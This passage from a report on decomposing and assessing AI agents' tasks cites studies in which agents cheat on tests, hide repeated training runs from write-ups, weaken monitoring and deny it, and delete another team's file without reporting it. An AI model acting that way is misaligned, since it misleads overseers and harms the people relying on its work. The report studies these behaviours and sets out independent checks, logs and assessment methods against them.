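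*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Twenty-two models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and an audit covered all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

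How a company describes its check can affect how often agents cheat. In Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. A company that lets agents read each other's work should therefore keep rejected submissions out of the shared record as well as refusing to use them.

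Models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

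Faisal also describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The work would have passed a check that measured only free space. The other team would have learned about the deletion when its software stopped working.

A low average rate of misbehavior is reassuring, but the agent may still misbehave in some situations. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra play chess against a strong program in what the instructions called a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final message. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that excluded outside help, the model used the engine in none of 5 runs.

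Hoang concludes that some apparent cheating may come from unclear criteria, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them among its abilities. Five runs are too few to show that the behaviour disappeared, because a model that still used the engine 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five. But the change from 20 out of 20 is too large to dismiss, and it is a good reason to settle what counts as finished before the work starts, as the manager does in the revised division of the library job.

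Unclear criteria don't excuse the silence about the engine. If the model had mentioned it, a reader could have decided whether it was allowed.

### What agents leave out of their reports

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that shows how a report can mislead without containing a false statement. Two agents, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips, without internet access, to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

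Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous assessment, and 15% after the researchers discounted improper gains and allowed for slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats in the record as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

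Repeating a run and reporting only the best score can greatly inflate the result. Suppose a useless method produces scores that vary randomly around the old average with a standard deviation of one point. A single run is as likely to be below the average as above it, but the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above it on average, which will look like an improvement. Checking the reported score against the log won't reveal the problem, because the score is real. The reader has to know how many other runs there were.

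Asking an agent directly doesn't reliably fill such gaps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked its cybersecurity tests for cheating, which it defines as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model it checked attempted to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards, the models said their actions were wrong less than half the time. In OpenAI's October account, one of the agents that weakened their monitoring also falsely denied having done so.

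Reading a model's reasoning helps only sometimes. In Epoch AI's transcripts, both agents recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. But AISI found that models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it, so a reviewer who looked only for suspicious reasoning would miss many cases. A log of the tool calls is better evidence, because an agent can't have any effect without making them.

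The wording of questions also matters, because a model that interpreted the rules loosely could sincerely answer no to "Did you cheat?", which calls for a judgement. If people instead ask which outside tools the model used and how many runs it did, they can compare the answer with the log. The library agent's report should likewise name the files it changed, the tests it ran or skipped and the versions now in use, because the manager would learn much less from "The upgrade was successful".

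### Training models to confess

OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that training could improve a model's account of its own behaviour. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, they asked it for a "confession", in which it listed the instructions it was supposed to follow and assessed whether it had followed them. They rewarded the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation did not reduce the reward for the original answer, so training gave the model no incentive to hide what it had done.

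The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how honest it was afterwards. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it hid or overlooked 22% of its violations. If it misbehaved in 50%, that share would be about 9%.

The method supports treating honest reporting as a skill that developers can train separately from the work. It also shows the value of separating the two rewards. This resembles financial independence on a small scale, because judging the report does not reduce the reward for the answer. But a model can only confess to failures it recognises. If it misunderstood the manager's request, it may honestly report that it did everything asked.

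### Where each activity belongs

**Correction belongs to the core task.** An agent that relies on someone else to find and repair its ordinary mistakes performs only part of the task, however good its first attempt is. The agent can find mistakes with a test that a developer wrote, just as a car uses its sensors, but it should run the test and act on the result itself.

An assessor can save the agent's work before and after it corrects itself and compare the two versions. If the agent spoils at least as many good results as it fixes bad ones, the company should stop letting it correct its own work, at least for that kind of task. If most capable agents did this, it would count against including correction in a general definition.

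**Acceptance stays outside the core task.** The agent decides when its work is ready to hand over. The company then uses the work only if someone with the authority approves it or it passes a check that the agent cannot alter. The checker should start from the principal's request rather than the agent's account of it. For small tasks that are easy to undo, the principal can accept every result in advance, but that is still the principal's decision.

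The best evidence against this rule would come from a test with planted errors. If the agent caught as many of them as an independent checker did, including errors that came from misunderstanding the request, the separate check would add cost and delay for little benefit. If the checker missed the same errors as the agent, the company would need a different checker, but the case for an independent check would be just as strong.

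**The core task includes telling the principal what happened, but not keeping the record.** The agent has to warn people in time when they need to decide something, and report what it did at the end. A separate program should record the tool calls in a log that the agent can read but not change. If the agent's report contradicts the log, the log takes precedence. A company that sells agents could also be required to report serious incidents to a regulator, as carmakers are, whatever the agent reported.

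To test this rule, a company can check the logs from a sample of finished jobs for anything important that the reports omitted. If it found almost no omissions over many jobs, including ones that went badly, it could rely on the reports for routine work and keep the logs for investigations. The rule would also be wrong in the other direction if people could get everything they needed from the logs in time to act on it, because an agent could then do its whole job without writing a report.

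## Testing the finished decomposition on two agents

The decisions made so far are enough to fill in one table for the library example. "Inside" means that a function is part of the core task, whoever performs it, just as steering is part of the dynamic driving task (DDT) whether a driver or a feature does it. The performers come from the company's revised division of the work.

| Function | Layer | Core task | Performer | Checker |
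|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Receive the request | Tactical | Inside | Agent | Manager |
| 2 Settle what counts as finished | Strategic | Outside | Manager | Security officer |
| 3 Read the advisory | Operational | Inside | Agent | Scan for vulnerable versions |
| 4 Find every use of the library | Operational | Inside | Agent | Scan for vulnerable versions |
| 5 Choose a version | Tactical | Inside | Agent | Developer |
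| 6 Decide on the steps | Tactical | Inside | Agent | No separate check |
| 7 Ask for access | Tactical | Inside | Agent | Owner of the system |
| 8 Edit the version file | Operational | Inside | Agent | Tests, developer |
| 9 Edit the code | Operational | Inside | Agent | Tests, developer |
| 10 Run the tests | Operational | Inside | Agent | Log of tool calls |
| 11 Find the cause of a failure | Tactical | Inside | Agent | Tests |
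| 12 Notice a conflicting change | Both | Inside | Agent, alerted by software | Colleague |
| 13 Reconcile the changes | Tactical | Inside | Agent | Tests, colleague |
| 14 Keep track of the time | Both | Inside | Agent, with a timer | Manager |
| 15 Decide what gives way | Strategic | Outside | Manager | Security officer |
| 16 Get approval for the release | Tactical | Inside | Agent | Release system |
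| 17 Deploy the new version | Operational | Inside | Agent | Error-rate alert |
| 18 Check the running service | Both | Inside | Software and developer | Planted faults |
| 19 Undo the release | Both | Inside | Developer decides, agent carries it out | Error-rate alert |
| 20 Report the outcome | Tactical | Inside | Agent | Log of tool calls |

"Both" means tactical and operational.

### The close rows

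Receiving the request (1) could be outside, because the manager's decision to send it certainly is. But the agent has to read the message, find the deadline and notice what the manager left open, and a mistake in any of these spoils every later step.

Choosing a version (5) is inside only because the manager would accept any safe version that keeps the service working. For access (7) and approval (16), only making the request is inside.

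Checking the running service (18) was the hardest to place, because it could be correction or acceptance. The row covers two facts, whether the service works and whether it still contains a vulnerable version, so it counts as correction and belongs inside.

However, the alert about the service goes to the developer, who decides whether to undo the release (19). The agent therefore doesn't perform the complete core task, and a vendor shouldn't claim that it does. The agent would come closer if it received the alert too and could start the reversal itself.

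### An assistant that buys things unasked

Suppose a personal assistant reads its owner's mail, books travel and may spend up to $500 without asking. A friend emails her about a wedding in Lisbon. The assistant sees that her calendar is free and fares are rising, so it buys a non-refundable ticket for $280 and orders a gift before she has decided whether to go.

OpenAI's dots are more restricted than the wedding assistant, which doesn't wait for approval. When nobody has asked for anything, their background research is read-only, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026). *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes how one early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once the tester approved.

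Much of the library table still applies. Looking up fares is like reading the advisory, and paying is like deploying. These rows change:

| Library function | Assistant's version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Receive the request | Notice an invitation and decide to act on it | Moves outside, although the assistant performs it |
| 2 Settle what counts as finished | Decide whether the job includes a gift | Stays outside, but the assistant performs it |
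| 5 Choose a version | Choose a flight | Moves outside unless the owner has stated her preferences |
| 10 Run the tests | None | Disappears |
| 16 Get approval | Rely on the $500 allowance | Nobody approves the individual purchase |
| 18 Check the running service | Read the confirmation email | Shows that the ticket exists, but not that she wants it |
| 19 Undo the release | Cancel the ticket | Depends on the airline |

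The boundary is harder to draw because nobody clearly set a goal. If the owner once said "book me a flight whenever I accept an invitation", she set the goal in advance, and the assistant should have waited for her to accept. If she said "look after my travel", the invitation could be an event within a standing assignment or a reason to start a new one. Whether the purchase is part of the core task therefore depends on her earlier instruction, so an assessor who sees only the assistant's actions can't tell.

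The list of functions also has no fixed end, since tomorrow's mail may start a different kind of job. A separate table for each kind of work, such as travel, bills and shopping, is more practical. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* when they assigned autonomy levels to 30 products from public information. Using the levels based on the user's role, they found that ChatGPT Agent's single interface ranged from answering questions (Level 1) to acting on websites (Level 4). Users might not expect a request to have consequences outside the chat.

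### Would two assessors agree?

A table like this is only useful if other people would fill it in the same way. Suppose two assessors get the list of twenty library functions and a one-sentence definition of the core task, but not the finished table. These ratings are invented:

| | B: inside | B: outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: inside** | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| **A: outside** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total** | 12 | 8 | 20 |

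A and B agree on 16 of the 20 functions, or 80%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. A puts 70% of the functions inside and B puts 60% inside. If they assigned ratings at random in those proportions, both would say "inside" 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6) and "outside" 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4), so they would agree 54% of the time.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the assessors achieved. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, uses it in the standard form:

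κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, κ = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so the assessors' agreement was a little more than halfway from chance to perfect. The calculation requires the same two people to rate every function. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agents don't meet this condition.

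With only 20 functions, kappa is also unstable. If A had put one more function inside, to match B, kappa would have risen to 0.67. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every rating is the same, as in the finished table, where 18 of the 20 functions are inside. Two assessors who each excluded a single function, but different ones, would agree on 90% of the list and have a kappa slightly below zero. *Beyond Training* (2026) had this problem with seven items and a skewed set of ratings, so it reported raw agreement beside kappa. Anyone testing a decomposition should also report both.

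### Repairing the definitions

The four disputed rows are more useful than the kappa. Suppose they are these:

| Function | Why the assessors disagreed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Choose a version | A assumed that any safe version would do, and B did not | State that a choice is inside if the principal would accept any of the options |
| 14 Keep track of the time | A excluded it because a timer does it | State that the boundary doesn't depend on the performer |
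| 18 Check the running service | A read it as correction, B as acceptance | Split it into two entries |
| 20 Report the outcome | B thought the task ended with the release | State that the task ends when the principal knows the outcome |

Disagreements often come from a single unclear boundary. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two raters scoring 11 benchmarks on one dimension agreed on 8, for a kappa of 0.577, almost the same as that in the invented example. The paper attributes the low figure to two neighbouring levels being hard to tell apart.

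Explicit scoring rules seem to help raters agree. *SoK* (2026), which charts what language models can do in software vulnerability research, had AI agents rate the level of autonomy reached. In a first comparison, the researchers agreed with the agents on only 10 of 16 cases. They then wrote down their scoring preferences and had the agents rate everything again. Two of the researchers later agreed with each other on 88% of levels (a kappa of 0.83), and with the agents at a similar rate. The comparisons used different samples, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

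Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, classified survey answers from 448 Microsoft developers by how much autonomy each developer would accept from AI. They applied yes-or-no tests in a fixed order and stopped at the first that fitted. Two researchers independently coded a sample and reached a weighted kappa of 0.94, a measure of agreement that penalises near misses less than larger differences. About 8% of the answers fell between two levels and got a boundary label. Someone assessing agents could also use such a label and note what would settle the classification. But an agent's behaviour is probably harder to classify than the developers' descriptions of what they would allow.

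High agreement between assessors doesn't show that a definition is right. Suppose both assessors excluded functions 1, 2, 7, 15 and 16. The finished table counts three of those as inside, but comparing the assessors' answers wouldn't reveal the difference because they agreed on all five. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) found a similar gap when testing a scale for methods of checking language models' answers. Once the rules were explicit, copies of a language model agreed with one another at kappas of about 0.77 to 0.84, but their agreement with Yin stayed between 0.43 and 0.55. After repairing the definitions, a company should therefore give them to new assessors with a different list of functions, and compare the assessors' answers with its own as well as with each other.

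### What an agent's code can show

Lassiter and Bent note that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which require running the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried reading the code instead, which is cheaper and can't cause harm during the test. They chose ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents, and gave each a low, middle or high rating on five attributes:

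- **Actions:** whether the agent can only talk, use specific tools, or run any code.
- **Environment:** how well the software is isolated from the computer it runs on and the internet.
- **Orchestration:** whether the exchanges between agents follow a fixed order, or can continue without limit.
- **Human involvement:** whether the agent always consults the user, sometimes does, or never does.
- **Observability:** whether users can see what the agent is doing.

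The ratings came largely from particular settings. One AutoGen setting, for example, determines whether an agent waits for a person after every step, only before it finishes, or never. Eight of the ten applications got the highest rating for actions, and seven got the highest rating for human involvement. Developers mostly kept the framework's defaults, so whoever chooses those defaults strongly influences how much oversight agents get.

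The three raters' overall agreement was 0.64, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa ranged from 0.67 for orchestration to 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine several frameworks. Reading code therefore doesn't guarantee that raters will agree, even on what an agent can do.

Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) classifies 13 coding agents from their source code. It ties each analysis to a fixed version because several agents kept changing, and records uncertainty where the code is ambiguous. *AgentFlow* (2026) automates part of the work by mapping how an agent program's prompts, tools, memory and control rules depend on one another. It found 238 risky paths from a prompt to a tool across 5,399 programs. *Agents as Software* (2026) argues for checking written instructions too, for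 example to find vague rules about when an agent should refer a decision to a person.

For the library agent, inspecting the code could fill in much of the performer column. It would show whether the release command waits for approval and whether the agent receives alerts about colleagues' edits. It couldn't fill in the core-task column, because the line that writes a version number looks the same whether or not the manager would have accepted another version. Cihon and colleagues left goal-setting to future work, and Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. Code inspection is best as a first step, followed by trial runs.

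### A check by change

An assessor can test the table by changing the goal, the environment or the tools, predicting from the table which functions will change, and comparing the prediction with the log of a trial run. The assessor should first run the job several times unaltered, because agents vary from run to run, and then change one thing at a time.

| Change | Should change | Should stay the same |
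|---|---|---|
| **Goal:** the manager rules out any interruption | 2 and 15 get new answers, and the plan (6) follows | 3 and 4 |
| **Environment:** a second team starts editing the same files | 12 and 13 happen more often, and so do the tests (10) | 2 and 15 |
| **Tools:** the agent loses its release command | The developer takes over 17 and the reversal in 19 | The whole core-task column |

A wrong prediction helps locate a mistake in the table or the list of functions. Suppose that, when the second team starts editing, the agent gives up on the Friday deadline without telling anyone. Function 15 has changed, so the agent has been making a decision that the table assigns to the manager. Or suppose that, once the manager rules out interruptions, the agent stops searching programs that it couldn't upgrade without one. Function 4 then contains a hidden decision about what counts as finished,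 which needs its own entry in the list.

The same check shows why the personal assistant is harder to assess. If an assistant with a broad purpose got a tool for completing purchases without approval, then according to the table, paying would move from the owner to the assistant. But the assistant might also start looking for things to buy. The tool would then have changed which goals the assistant takes up as well as who carries them out, so the assessor would have to repeat the trial in which the assistant is given no assignment before trusting the old initiative grade.
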